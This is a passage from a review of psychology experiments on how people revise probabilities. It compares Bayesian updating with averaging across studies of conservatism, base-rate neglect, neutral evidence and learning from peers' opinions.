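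Edwards favoured the explanation that subjects combined the evidence incorrectly. In several experiments, a single shrinking factor described their revisions about equally well whatever mix of colours they had drawn, although the factor changed with the contents of the bags and the length of the sequence. He also pointed to subjects who had supplied their own likelihoods and still revised less than those likelihoods required. Benjamin objects that these subjects may have been unsure of their likelihoods, in which case applying Bayes' rule to the stated figures sets the wrong standard. Benjamin finds some evidence for all three explanations and thinks experiments should now measure how much each contributes.

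### Neutral evidence

If people do combine samples badly, they may be averaging them. James Shanteau tested this in experiments published in 1970 and 1972 by asking subjects to rate the probability that a series of samples came from one of two known populations. The ratings often looked more like estimates of the proportion in the population than answers from Bayes' rule. Shanteau modelled each rating as a weighted average of the samples so far and a neutral initial impression. Because an average stays within the range of its items, a person who averages will usually look conservative.

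Many rules that produce cautious answers would fit such ratings fairly well, so Shanteau turned to a stricter test using neutral evidence. In his 1975 experiments, neutral samples moved subjects' judgments towards the middle, as averaging predicts, and an averaging model fitted the data much better than a multiplying one.

Troutman and Shanteau extended the test in 1977. In one of their two experiments, an experimenter drew beads, with replacement, from one of two equally likely boxes. One box had 70 red, 30 white and 50 blue beads, and the other had 30 red, 70 white and 50 blue. After two white beads, the subjects gave the box with more white beads an average probability of 69.9 per cent (the correct figure is 84.5). The experimenter then drew a sample of no beads and asked for another judgment. The average fell to 66.9 per cent, a drop of three points with a standard error of one. The subjects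 did understand that an empty sample carried no information, because they answered 50 per cent when it came first.

Blue beads are equally common in both boxes, and one red bead cancels one white one. Blue samples and mixed red-and-white samples both reduced confidence by more than the empty sample did. These larger effects have not held up consistently. In 2004 Labella and Koehler ran several similar experiments and found that irrelevant beads had no effect, while a mixed sample made subjects more confident. When they presented all the beads at once, adding a mixed set did weaken the judgments. They did not test an empty sample, which had produced the smallest of Troutman and Shanteau's effects.

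### Weaker support after stronger support

Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, tested her prediction that weak supporting evidence lowers people's confidence when it follows stronger support. Her subjects were students who imagined maintaining milling machines.

In the first experiment, 41 male students judged whether a machine was working normally or was broken. A normal machine makes parts that are slightly too large about as often as parts that are slightly too small, but about 75 per cent of a broken machine's parts are too large. In the second experiment, 39 men and women judged which of two repairs a machine needed. One fault makes about 75 per cent of the parts too small, and the other makes about 75 per cent too large.

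On each trial, a screen showed a sample of ten parts, and the student moved an arrow along a scale between the two hypotheses. A second sample from the same machine then replaced the first, and the student moved the arrow again. The first experiment used samples with three to nine large parts, the rest small, and paired them in all 49 combinations. The second used samples with one to nine large parts, in all 81 combinations. After 15 practice trials, every student judged each pair twice.

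The answers to the first samples already showed strong conservatism. In the second experiment, a sample with seven large parts and three small ones justifies a probability of almost 0.99 that the machine makes mostly large parts, but the average rating was 0.74. For every kind of sample, the rating was close to the proportion of large parts, as if the students had started from that number.

In the first experiment, the best evidence that a machine was normal was a sample with only three large parts, because a broken machine would hardly ever produce one. The odds in favour of a normal machine were about 38 to 1 for this sample, compared with about 4 to 1 for a sample split evenly. Only 15 students ranked the samples correctly. Another 12 ranked them in reverse order, treating the even split as the best evidence, apparently because it most resembled a normal machine's output. Eleven more put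 the even split first but ranked the other two samples correctly. Lopes suspected that the story was partly to blame, because it sounds odd to say that a surplus of undersized parts shows a machine is working well. She analysed the three groups separately.

The table shows how often students moved the arrow in the direction that Bayes' rule requires when both samples favoured the same hypothesis. The first two columns of results come from Lopes's 1981 report, which kept all the students. The 1985 paper left out 22 people, across the two experiments, whose final answers depended only on the second sample.

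| Group | Students | Weaker sample first | Stronger sample first | Stronger first, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ranked samples correctly | 15 | 89% | 35% | 56% |
| Experiment 1, ranked samples by resemblance | 12 | 86% | 30% | 30% |
| Experiment 1, mixed ranking | 11 | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Experiment 2 | 39 | 92% | 25% | 40% |

In every group, students usually moved the arrow correctly when the stronger sample came second, and much less often when it came first. Excluding students who discarded the first sample matters because they would make the predicted error without averaging anything. Six of the 15 students who had ranked the samples correctly did this. Among the other nine, just over half of the adjustments were right. Five students in each experiment both ranked the samples correctly and adjusted in the right direction, so at least a few people reasoned as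 Bayes' rule requires.

### Averages without arithmetic

Lopes attributed these errors to step-by-step adjustment rather than to any calculation of averages. On her account, a subject turns each new sample into a position on the scale and moves the arrow part of the way towards it, without going back to the earlier sample.

This procedure loses information about earlier samples, which matters when two samples conflict. In one pair from the second experiment, the first sample had one large part and nine small ones, and the second had eight large and two small. Together they contained nine large parts and eleven small ones, so the correct probability that the machine made mostly large parts was 0.10. The students started at 0.09 and ended at 0.59, on the wrong side of 0.5. When the samples came in the opposite order, they ended at 0.28. Anyone keeping a running count of the parts would have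 given the same answer both times. A student who looked only at the gap between the new sample and the arrow had no reason to notice that the earlier sample was more lopsided.

In both orders, the average student moved about 70% of the way from their current answer to the value of the new sample. Much of this movement came from the 15 students who used only the second sample. If they moved all the way, the other 24 must have moved about halfway on average, which is how far someone who weights the two samples equally would move.

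Other researchers have found that people's answers depend on how the evidence is grouped, as one would expect if people adjust in steps. Bayes' rule gives the same answer however the evidence is grouped. In a 2003 study by Shu and Wu, subjects who saw ten signals one at a time reached a different conclusion from those who saw the same ten in twos or fives.

The adjustment account also has to explain why people sometimes multiply, as they appear to do when they judge what a gamble is worth. Lopes points out that the adjustment then goes in only one direction. A person can start from the prize and scale it down in proportion to the chance of winning. In the milling task, the next sample might call for an adjustment in either direction, so moving the estimate towards that sample seems natural. It may also matter whether each piece of evidence points to only one hypothesis. When subjects in a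 1979 experiment by Oden judged whether a character was a T or an F, their answers followed the ratio rule that Bayes' theorem prescribes. A bar at the top left can only suggest a T, whereas a sample with six small parts and four large ones contains some evidence for both hypotheses. Lopes also found that telling subjects to deal with the more informative sample first made their weighting more like a Bayesian's.

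This explanation has lasted, and Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite Shanteau's and Lopes's work among extensive evidence that people tend to combine cues by adding when they have to consider them one after another with limited mental capacity. But the evidence for the adjustment process itself is indirect, because Lopes inferred it from the direction of people's errors, and someone who actually calculated averages would make the same errors.

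### Asking for the average

If people average naturally, an experimenter could ask them for an average and do the remaining arithmetic. Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, tried this with sticks that were yellow at one end and blue at the other. The sticks came from one of two populations, which averaged 4.05 and 2.45 inches of yellow. Twenty students saw eight sequences of four sticks and marked their certainty on a scale of odds after each stick. Half marked their total certainty so far. The others marked their average certainty per stick, and the researchers multiplied the logarithm of each answer by the number of sticks.

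The slope of the students' answers against the correct log odds was 0.28 for those who judged the total and 1.26 for those who judged the average. The second group's answers were slightly too extreme, but their slope was much closer to the correct value of 1. Their answers also followed the correct ones more consistently, with an average correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.69.

The slope is about as low as one would expect if people gave an average when asked for a total. After four sticks, the average is a quarter of the total. If every stick were equally informative, a person who made this mistake would have a slope of one third over the whole sequence.

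A second experiment, with 90 students, added a group who judged each stick separately. Their slope averaged 1.36, almost the same as the 1.37 for average certainty, while the slope for total certainty was again low at 0.37. The students therefore didn't underestimate the evidence in a single stick, which counts against the idea that misjudging evidence causes conservatism in this task.

The experiments can't distinguish between the other two explanations. An average is easier for people who combine by averaging, but it also spares them from giving extreme answers. Eils and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a remedy and not its cause. They also taught the procedure with detailed examples, so the results show that people can average certainty well when told to, not that they do so unprompted.

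### Noise around the right answer

On a more charitable view, people reason by the rules of probability but make random errors. On a scale that stops at 0 and 1, such errors can look like conservatism, even in someone who has no tendency to average samples and no reluctance to give extreme answers. Suppose someone judges a probability by thinking of many possible cases and counting those that fit, but misreads one case in ten. If the true probability is p, the expected answer is 0.1 + 0.8p. A probability of 0.97 becomes about 0.88 on average, while a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

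This kind of noise explains part of the shortfall but doesn't easily explain the results of the tests above. Drawing no beads leaves the correct probability unchanged, so the average answer shouldn't fall. In Lopes's task, a second sample that favours the same hypothesis raises the correct probability, so random errors should send the arrow the wrong way less than half the time. The nine students who ranked the samples correctly and used both fit this pattern, with 56 per cent of their adjustments in the right direction. After strong evidence, the correct probability is already so close to 1 that a little noise would hide any further increase. The other groups were right only 30 to 40 per cent of the time even after the exclusions, which is harder to explain by chance. However, students may have left the arrow where it was for some of the remaining answers, and the published percentages don't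 separate these from downward moves.

In several of the newer experiments that Benjamin reviews, between a third and a half of the participants did not change their answer when they received a signal. One researcher attributed all of the conservatism to these cases, but others still found conservatism after removing them. An average revision of half the correct size may therefore come from a mixture of people who revise almost fully and people who do not revise at all.

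*Imprecise probabilistic inference from sequential data* (2024) reports that subjects' estimates of the probability of a binary event departed systematically from Bayesian inference, even on average. Random scatter around the right answer can't fully explain this, because it would have averaged out. Averaging would not remove noise that pulls answers towards the middle, as in the example of misread cases.

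### Neglected priors

People may also give too little weight to what they believed before, which is called base-rate neglect. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky told subjects that someone had picked a personality sketch at random from a file of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and the other heard that 70 were. Both groups read the same sketches, so the second group should have given odds of "engineer" about 5.4 times as high as the first group did. The odds it gave were only 1.2 times as high.

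Benjamin describes it with a version of Bayes' rule that has two adjustable weights:

posterior log odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × prior log odds

A Bayesian gives a weight of 1 to both the new evidence (c) and the previous log odds (d). In experiments that present evidence in stages and ask for a judgment after each stage, the estimates average 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d. People therefore give each new piece of evidence about half the weight a Bayesian would, and lose about an eighth of their previous log odds every time they revise.

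This rule offers another explanation of the empty sample. Reducing the log odds of 69.9 per cent by an eighth gives 67.7 per cent, close to the 66.9 per cent that Troutman and Shanteau observed. On this view, their subjects lost some of their earlier confidence because the experimenter had asked them to revise, rather than because they averaged in a neutral item. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar case. Subjects given no sketch answered with the base rate, but those given a sketch meant to be uninformative answered 50 per cent whichever base rate they had heard. Only some later attempts to repeat this result have succeeded.

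Strong enough neglect of the prior can even reproduce the error that Lopes found. In a 1992 experiment by Griffin and Tversky, subjects started with a prior of 90 per cent and then learned that six of ten draws supported the same hypothesis. The probability should have risen to 95 per cent, but the median answer was 70 per cent.

For Lopes's own data, whether the predicted rating rises or falls after a second sample depends on the estimate of d, the share of their earlier log odds that people keep. Students in her second experiment gave a rating of 0.91 when their first sample had nine large parts and one small one, and 0.67 when it had six large and four small. If the six-large sample follows the nine-large one, a d of 0.88 predicts a rise from 0.91 to 0.94. Studies that present a sample all at once give a lower estimate of 0.60, which predicts a fall to 0.89. Averaging predicts a much larger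 fall, to 0.79 if both samples count equally.

A long run of agreeing evidence would separate the two accounts more sharply. With weights of 0.53 and 0.88, the first red chip from a 70/30 bag would raise a person's estimate from 0.5 to 0.61, and further red chips would eventually raise it to nearly 0.98. The estimate of a person who averages would never pass the value they gave to a single chip.

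### When people revise too much

People sometimes revise their probabilities too much. In one well-known problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 per cent are green, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The probability that it was green is 41 per cent. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, 36 per cent of them answered 80 per cent, the most common answer, and only about a tenth came close to the correct one. Neglecting the prior leads to overreaction here because the evidence points against a strong prior.

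People can also overreact when the priors are even, if the hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Griffin and Tversky described to participants samples of 12 draws, with between 7 and 10 of one type. That type made up 60 per cent of one population and 25 per cent of the other in one version of the problem, and 60 and 50 per cent in another. The table gives the median probability participants assigned to the sample having come from the 60 per cent population.

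| Draws of that type | Share of the sample | Answer, 60 against 25 | Correct | Answer, 60 against 50 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58% | 60% | 95% | 55% | 54% |
| 8 | 67% | 70% | 98% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 75% | 80% | 99.8% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 83% | 90% | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |

The subjects gave similar answers in both versions, all close to the proportion in the sample. This habit made them far too cautious when the populations were very different and slightly too bold when they were nearly alike. It is also consistent with the milling experiments, where students started from the proportion of large parts.

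Benjamin adds that people may revise too much when new evidence agrees with what they already believe. This tendency works against base-rate neglect, which weakens the existing belief. He guesses that the tendency outweighs base-rate neglect when the prior is close to even and that the reverse is true when the prior is extreme, but in 2018 he knew of no experiment on how the two interact.

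## Experiments on learning from peers

Researchers who study learning from peers usually ask participants for an opinion, show them what others think, and then ask again. Some ask only for a best guess, others also ask for a confidence rating, and a few ask for a whole belief distribution. The choice matters because Bayesian updating and averaging often predict the same best guess.

### Several advisers, one forecast

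Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, compared the two rules directly. Their participants made many decisions, each time combining probability forecasts from two or three advisers into a single probability. The advisers had based their forecasts on several diagnostic cues, some of which were related to one another, and their information overlapped to varying degrees.

Budescu and Yu compared the participants' answers with two models. One averages the advisers' probabilities. The other is a naive version of Bayes' rule, which treats the advisers as independent given the truth and therefore multiplies their odds. Overall, the answers were closest to the average, but they came closer to naive Bayes when the advisers gave extreme forecasts, agreed closely with one another and left the participants confident. When the advisers disagreed, participants were less confident and a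 simple average predicted their answers well.

Part of averaging's success may come from cases in which the two rules give similar answers. If one adviser says 0.8 and another says 0.3, the average is 0.55, and multiplying the odds from an even prior gives 0.63. The gap is wider when both advisers say 0.7, as in the earlier example. Cases of agreement are therefore often a better test of which rule people use, and participants moved towards naive Bayes when advisers closely agreed.

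Overlap in the cues advisers have seen makes the results harder to interpret. When advisers agree because they have seen the same cues, the average of their estimates is also the right answer. A Bayesian who suspected some overlap would give an answer between the average and the naive Bayesian figure, as these participants often seem to have done. The experiments are therefore evidence against the assumption that people treat advisers as independent, but less clear evidence against Bayesian updating itself.

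At least the measure was suitable, because the two rules predict different probabilities for a yes-or-no question. In most later experiments, participants answered questions about quantities or tastes, for which a best guess is much weaker evidence of the rule they used.

### Moving further when unsure

In *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments*, De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017) asked people how much they liked 210 products from Amazon and how confident they were in each rating. Later, in a brain scanner, the participants saw each product again with its real reviews, including the average star rating and the number of reviewers, and gave both ratings again. The analysis covered 18 people.

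Participants' second ratings of a product moved towards the reviewers' average. They moved further when the participant had been less confident at first and when more people had reviewed the product. De Martino and colleagues concluded that people combine their own opinion with other people's "in a Bayesian fashion", weighting each by its reliability.

Park, Goïame and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups*, reported a similar pattern in a mock jury. Participants read 52 murder cases, chose a prison sentence for each and rated their confidence. They then saw the average sentence chosen by either five or 20 other jurors and could revise their own. On average, they left their sentence unchanged in 24 cases and moved towards the group in 28. They moved further when they were less confident and gave the larger group more credibility.

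Older accounts of conformity don't explain both results. Park and colleagues point out that if people changed their minds only to reduce the discomfort of disagreeing, the size of the disagreement would matter but the reliability of each side would not.

Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2022), in *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, studied people's existing beliefs about the world. Participants read statements such as "The earth is flat", rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be true, and estimated how many people in 100 believed it. In a second round, they first saw how many of ten survey respondents believed the statement. For half the statements, this proportion roughly matched the participant's own estimate, and for the other half it was about 40 percentage points higher.

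In the first experiment, with 366 people in the analysis, the inflated numbers raised the average likelihood rating by 5.4 points, and matching numbers raised it by 0.5. In a second experiment, which disguised the survey results as part of a memory test, the increases were 6.6 and 1.2 points. When the numbers were inflated, beliefs that had started closer to 50 moved more. Orticio and colleagues took this as a sign of rational updating, in which social evidence has more effect on an uncertain belief.

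They inferred certainty from a rating's distance from 50 and did not ask about it separately. Bayes' rule predicts larger movements near the middle of a probability scale anyway. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 60, but one of 5 per cent only to about 7.

The simplest averaging rule predicts the opposite. Suppose people move a tenth of the way from their own rating towards the percentage of respondents who believe the claim. If 60% believe it, someone who rated it 5 moves up 5.5 points, and someone who rated it 45 moves up only 1.5. The results count against this rule, but under Anderson's theory people can also give more weight to an initial impression they hold firmly.

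The condition with matching numbers also showed a sign of averaging. A Bayesian who sees what they expected has little reason to revise, yet the more certain ratings tended to move further. Orticio and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which people with more certain beliefs usually saw a survey figure further from their own rating. An averaging learner would move towards that figure, but extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle when people rate the same thing again.

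### What reliability weighting shows

An averaging rule predicts the same revisions as Bayesian updating if it gives opinions the same weights. Results like these therefore don't show that people are Bayesian, although researchers often conclude that they do because people give more weight to more reliable opinions.

Suppose a participant gives a pair of headphones three stars, and the reviewers' average is 4.5. Represent each opinion as a bell curve, with a variance of 1 for the participant and 0.5 for the reviewers' average. Under Bayes' rule, the new best guess is:

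(3 × 1/1 + 4.5 × 1/0.5) / (1/1 + 1/0.5) = 4 stars

This is Anderson's averaging rule with an initial impression of weight 1 and a second item of weight 2. Both rules would predict a smaller change if the participant had been more confident (3.75 stars with a variance of 0.5) or if there had been fewer reviewers. Best guesses alone therefore can't distinguish a Bayesian with these variances from someone who averages with these weights.

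Birnbaum and colleagues had interpreted much the same pattern as evidence for averaging in their 1976 experiment on used cars. The later researchers added confidence ratings and brain scans and found similar behaviour, but called it Bayesian updating.

A good fit to the ratings doesn't show whether people use Bayesian updating or averaging. De Martino and colleagues' Bayesian model had 215 adjustable numbers for each participant, including one for the participant's underlying opinion of each product, to account for 420 ratings. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with the second ratings, but the researchers did not compare it with an averaging rule.

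Park and colleagues' Bayesian model scored 8.6 on a measure of misfit, against 14.1 for a linear regression and 20.6 for a model in which surprising opinions have more influence. The regression allowed the effect of disagreement to vary with confidence and group size, but it did not divide each weight by the total, as the averaging rule does. The result therefore favours one way of combining two opinions over two others, but it does not show whether that way should be called Bayesian.

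The same problem arises with financial forecasts. In *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021) collected 4,634 pairs of forecasts from 2,037 people. Participants predicted the price of gold, oil or a share index, then predicted it again after seeing a histogram of other people's predictions and a chart of past prices. A model that treated the new information as a single bell curve described the revisions better than a more elaborate Bayesian simulation that used the full range of prices. If the person's own opinion is also a bell curve, the simpler model's best guess is again a weighted average. Adjodah and colleagues acknowledge that a person's belief distribution can't be inferred from one forecast.

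A probability would be more informative, but only if researchers compare the right models. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people how probable it was that a group of cartoon characters followed a particular norm. The answers started near 0.5 and rose as participants watched more of the characters move in a straight line. A Bayesian model predicted these judgments more closely than a model that counted frequencies did. However, an average that includes a neutral initial impression also rises as similar items accumulate, which is how Anderson explained the set-size effect.

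Reliability weighting could still provide a test if researchers measured the size of the weights as well as their direction. If jurors are equally reliable and make independent errors, the average of 20 jurors has four times the precision of the average of five. Under Bayesian updating, if five jurors move a participant 20 per cent of the way towards their average, 20 jurors should move that participant 50 per cent of the way. Anderson's theory is compatible with any weight for the larger group. Researchers would need to account for any bias the jurors share, because their errors would then not be independent and the larger group would deserve less than four times the weight.

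Confidence after the revision could provide another test. Park and colleagues asked for confidence only before showing the group's opinion, but De Martino and colleagues asked before and after showing the reviewers' opinion. Confidence tended to fall when the reviewers disagreed with the participant. De Martino and colleagues presented this as a Bayesian prediction, but it doesn't follow from their model, in which the gap between the two opinions doesn't affect the final variance.

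Linear pooling predicts such a fall, and a Bayesian model can too if it assumes the participant is unsure whether the reviewers are competent or share the participant's taste. The confidence scale ran from "lower" to "higher" without numbers, so the researchers could not convert ratings into variances and check which account correctly predicted the size of the fall.

### One peer who agrees

Looking only at the average of peers' opinions can hide how people respond to each one. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020) therefore varied how spread out the peers' estimates were while keeping their average the same distance from the participant's first estimate. The 95 participants looked at a picture of a group of animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. They then saw three earlier participants' estimates and gave a second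 estimate.

The participants neither weighted all the estimates equally nor gave all the peers a smaller fixed weight. Suppose a participant first says 50, and the three peers average 70. With equal weights, the participant would move to 65, or 75 per cent of the way towards the peers' average, whether the peers said 68, 70 and 72 or 52, 70 and 88. With a smaller fixed weight on each peer, the participant would move less, but still by the same amount in both cases.

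| How the three peers' estimates were arranged | Average movement towards their mean |
|---|---|
| Close together | 42% |
| Two fairly near the participant, one far away | 37% |
| Spread out evenly | 29% |
| One very near the participant, two far away | 28% |

A single peer who agreed with the participant greatly reduced the influence of the others. In the two arrangements with such a peer, participants more often kept their first estimate or copied the peer who nearly matched it. When no peer agreed, they more often chose a number between their own estimate and the peers'.

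Assuming everyone was equally good at the task, participants also gave other people's estimates too little weight. A person who averages would move only 42 per cent of the way if they counted their own estimate about as heavily as four peers' estimates. The figure is low partly because people didn't move at all in many rounds, so it doesn't describe a typical revision.

A control condition suggests that people could combine the numbers. When participants saw four peers' estimates without seeing the picture, their answers were close to the plain average of the four, though estimates near each other counted somewhat more. The large discount appeared only when one of the four estimates was their own. People may have reasons for trusting their own estimates that an observer can't see, but these peers had viewed the same pictures and were also paid for accuracy.

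Molleman and colleagues compared 16 models built from four features. In the best model, a person first decides whether to keep their estimate, and is more likely to keep it when the nearest peer's estimate is close to their own. If they don't keep it, they update it by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to peers whose estimates are close to their own and to peers whose estimates are close to each other. Adding a separate tendency to copy the nearest peer did not reliably improve the fit.

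The Bayesian part of this model again produces a weighted average of bell curves. Its weights depend on the distances between opinions, much as Huang found when messages seemed far from the reader's own view. Neither theory can explain the results with fixed weights. An averaging learner could give distant opinions less weight, and a Bayesian learner could take great distance as a sign of incompetence. Participants gave only their best guesses, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that many people don't combine opinions when somebody already agrees with them.

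### Reports from a common source

Researchers have also tested whether people notice when several informants repeat the same evidence, which a Bayesian should count only once. In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) used two urns, one with five red balls for every blue ball and the other with five blue balls for every red ball. An experimenter emptied one urn into a bag. Three informants said it was the mostly red urn, but the participant's own ball was blue. The participant then judged which urn had filled the bag.

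In one condition, the informants sat in separate rooms and each had their own ball. In another, they each had their own ball but sat together and heard the earlier answers before speaking. In the last, all three looked at the same ball.

If the informants always name the urn they think more probable, Bayes' rule gives a different answer in each condition. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 125 and the participant's blue ball divides them by 5, so the odds for the red urn are 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96. When the informants speak in turn, the third would say "red" whatever colour her ball was, so only the first two reports count and the probability is 0.83. When the informants share one ball, that ball and the participant's cancel out, and the probability is 0.5.

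In the first two experiments, people took account of a shared ball but did not clearly respond to informants hearing each other. Whalen and colleagues then redesigned the task to increase the predicted difference between the conditions, and in the third experiment people responded to both kinds of dependence. Because the Bayesian model had no adjustable parameters, the researchers could not choose likelihoods afterwards to match people's answers.

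This is good evidence that people can notice shared information, but a change in the predicted direction doesn't show which rule they use. Suppose an averaging learner starts from a neutral 0.5, values each report of "red" at 5/6 and values the blue ball at 1/6. With equal weights, the learner's answer is 0.63 if all three reports count separately, but 0.5 if reports based on a single ball count as one. Telling the rules apart would require examining how far people moved towards the informants' answer.

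Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, found much less sensitivity when the exchange continued longer. Their participants imagined they had crashed on one of two planets. Two thirds of the fish on one planet were blue, and two thirds on the other were red. Over ten trials, a participant sometimes caught a fish, saw what two other people had concluded on earlier trials and marked an answer on a seven-point scale. They never saw what the others had caught.

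Suppose Cleo can hear Ben's answers. If Ben says "blue" and Cleo then says the same, she may have caught nothing herself. If she says "red" instead, she has probably caught several red fish. A careful learner would use these clues to work out who had new evidence, while a naive learner would infer the evidence behind each answer as though nobody had heard anyone else's.

The naive model best described most people's judgments across three experiments that included both computer-controlled and human partners. Participants tended to double count even when the researchers had told them who could see whose answers. Fränken and colleagues argue that this shortcut requires little computation and is surprisingly robust. They also found that simulated learners that assumed their peers reasoned carefully made systematic mistakes when interpreting real people's answers.

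This doesn't necessarily conflict with Whalen's results. Whalen's informants explained where their evidence came from, and each spoke once. In the fish task, the participant had to follow two people's changing answers over ten trials, and every answer might reflect earlier ones. People may be able to recognise that two informants share a source but still fail to trace how information spreads through repeated exchanges.

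The fish experiments don't show whether participants used Bayes' rule or averaging, because none of the three models compared was an averaging rule. The naive learner model applies Bayes' rule but wrongly treats the evidence as independent, and the most basic model applies the rule only to the participant's own fish. An answer on a seven-point scale is also too coarse to reveal a full belief distribution.

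### Asking for the whole distribution

In an earlier experiment, participants did report their beliefs as distributions. In *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2020) had participants imagine advising a political party on which of two candidates was more suitable for office. Participants used one slider to set the centre of a curve between the candidates and another to set how narrow it was, and could see the curve change as they adjusted it.

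The participants first learned the results of four tests, two won by each candidate. They drew a curve, saw the curves of three local people and then drew a final curve. Two locals strongly favoured the same candidate, and the third was nearly neutral. All three were very sure of their views. The researchers analysed the answers of 74 people.

We can compare the participants' final curves with the rules for combining distributions on a scale from 0 (full support for one candidate) to 1 (full support for the other). The table covers the condition in which the locals had formed their views independently. The predictions start from the prior that the four tests justify, and both kinds of pooling weight all four opinions equally.

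| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, trusting the locals fully | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Log-linear pooling | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Linear pooling | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Participants' average | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The means were consistent with all of these rules, but the standard deviations distinguish between them. Participants were much less certain than a Bayesian who trusted the locals would have been, but much more certain than someone who pooled linearly with equal weights. Log-linear pooling with equal weights came closest, though it still predicted narrower curves than participants drew.

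Bayes' rule fits the data better if the learner is more sceptical of the locals. When the learner counts the evidence behind each local's curve at about a tenth of its stated strength, the rule gives a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.09, very close to the participants' figures. This discount amounts to log-linear pooling with a weight of 1 for the learner's own opinion and about 0.1 for each local's.

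The sceptical account fits less well if it starts from the curves people drew before hearing from the locals. These curves had an average standard deviation of about 0.15, narrower than the 0.22 that the four tests justified. A learner who began with that much certainty and discounted the locals enough to match the final standard deviation would reach a mean of only about 0.61. These calculations use averages across participants, so they may not describe any one person.

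Fränken and colleagues concluded that people treated others' beliefs as much weaker evidence than their own experience. Participants were too certain after seeing four tests, and not certain enough after seeing the beliefs of locals whose curves implied the equivalent of dozens of tests. This discount may have been reasonable, because the locals had learned about the candidates from town hall debates, and a participant might well doubt that a debate could justify so much certainty. The Bayesian prediction in the table assumes that the locals deserved complete trust.

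The interface also let participants draw only curves with a single peak, whereas linear pooling of these opinions produces one peak near the neutral local and another near the two partisans. A participant who believed that one side was right, without knowing which, could have drawn only a broad hump between them, which would have hidden that belief.

The same experiment tested shared evidence. In one version of the story, the first local told the second, who gathered more evidence and told the third. The third local's nearly neutral view then contained everything the other two knew, so a learner should have combined their own belief with that view alone, which would have given a mean of 0.53. The participants' mean was 0.65, only slightly below the 0.67 they gave when the locals were independent.

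Participants were somewhat sensitive to whether the locals were independent, but this does not mean they corrected for much of the dependence. Their beliefs changed more when the locals were independent, on a measure that combines changes in the centre and width of the curve. Taken separately, neither the means nor the variances differed reliably between conditions.

### When a peer and one's own evidence disagree

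Asking people for their beliefs after each step can show whether they treat a neighbour's report like their own evidence. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) did this with students at University College London in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*. A good was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If it was worth 100, a draw produced a green ball 70 per cent of the time and a red ball 30 per cent of the time. If it was worth 0, these chances were reversed.

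The first student saw a ball and stated the probability that the good was valuable. The second student saw only that number and stated their own probability, then received a separate ball and stated another. The payment scheme rewarded accurate probabilities. The good had only two possible values, so each stated probability gave the student's whole belief distribution.

De Filippis and colleagues expressed every revision as a weight on the log-odds scale, where a weight of 1 means the student revised exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

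| Evidence | Median weight |
|---|---|
| The student's own ball, with no other information | 1.00 |
| The first student's stated probability | 0.94 |
| The student's own ball, agreeing with their belief after seeing the first student's answer | 0.96 |
| The student's own ball, contradicting that belief | 1.70 |

When a peer's answer and the student's own ball pointed the same way, the median final answer was close to the correct 84 per cent. Averaging can't easily produce this. A single ball led to a median answer of 70 per cent. Suppose a student averages each item with an initial impression of 50, and no item can have a value above 100. If the first item has the maximum value, the initial impression must have 1.5 times the item's weight to give an answer of 70. A second item with the same value and weight would then raise the answer only to 79. A lower item value that still gave 70 after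 one item would give an even lower answer after two.

This is among the clearest evidence for multiplication in learning from a peer. In Troutman and Shanteau's experiment, by contrast, two equally diagnostic beads took subjects only to about 70 per cent. The London students were paid for accurate answers, which may be one reason for the difference. A median also hides variation that a mean would include. The middle half of the weights for a confirming ball ran from 0.54 to 1.35, so many individuals were far from Bayesian.

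The students did less well at inferring what a peer had seen from the peer's answer. All the balls were about equally informative, and first students moved in the wrong direction only 3.5 per cent of the time. Any answer above 50 therefore almost certainly meant that the peer had seen a green ball, so an answer of 55 should have counted as much as one of 90. But the median weight was 0.48 when the peer's answer was between 50 and 67, and 1.31 when it was above 83. Students responded partly to the number itself, as Anderson's account of valuation would suggest.

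The asymmetry in the table departs from both rules in their simplest forms. Suppose a student trusts a peer enough to say 70 per cent and then sees a red ball. Under Bayes' rule, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the student returns to 50 per cent. Averaging the peer's answer and the ball with equal weights also gives 50. With a weight of 1.70 on the ball, the student's answer falls to about 36 per cent, as if the student had seen more than one red ball.

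A Bayesian student should trust the peer less after seeing the red ball, but this doesn't justify the lower answer. The first answer of 70 already allows for the possibility that the peer made a mistake, and the chance of drawing a red ball doesn't depend on the peer's competence once the value of the good is fixed, so reducing the peer's influence again would count the same doubt twice.

To test whether people overreact to any contradiction, De Filippis and colleagues ran a control condition in which one student saw both balls, with no peer involved. The median weight was 1.00 for a contradicting ball and 1.30 for a confirming one, so the extra weight on contradictions disappeared.

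Their explanation is that students consider several theories about the peer and, after each new piece of information, adopt the one that makes everything they have seen most probable. While the evidence is consistent, they assume the peer understood the task. When it conflicts, they switch to a theory in which the peer probably misunderstood it, and reason from that theory as though they had held it from the start.

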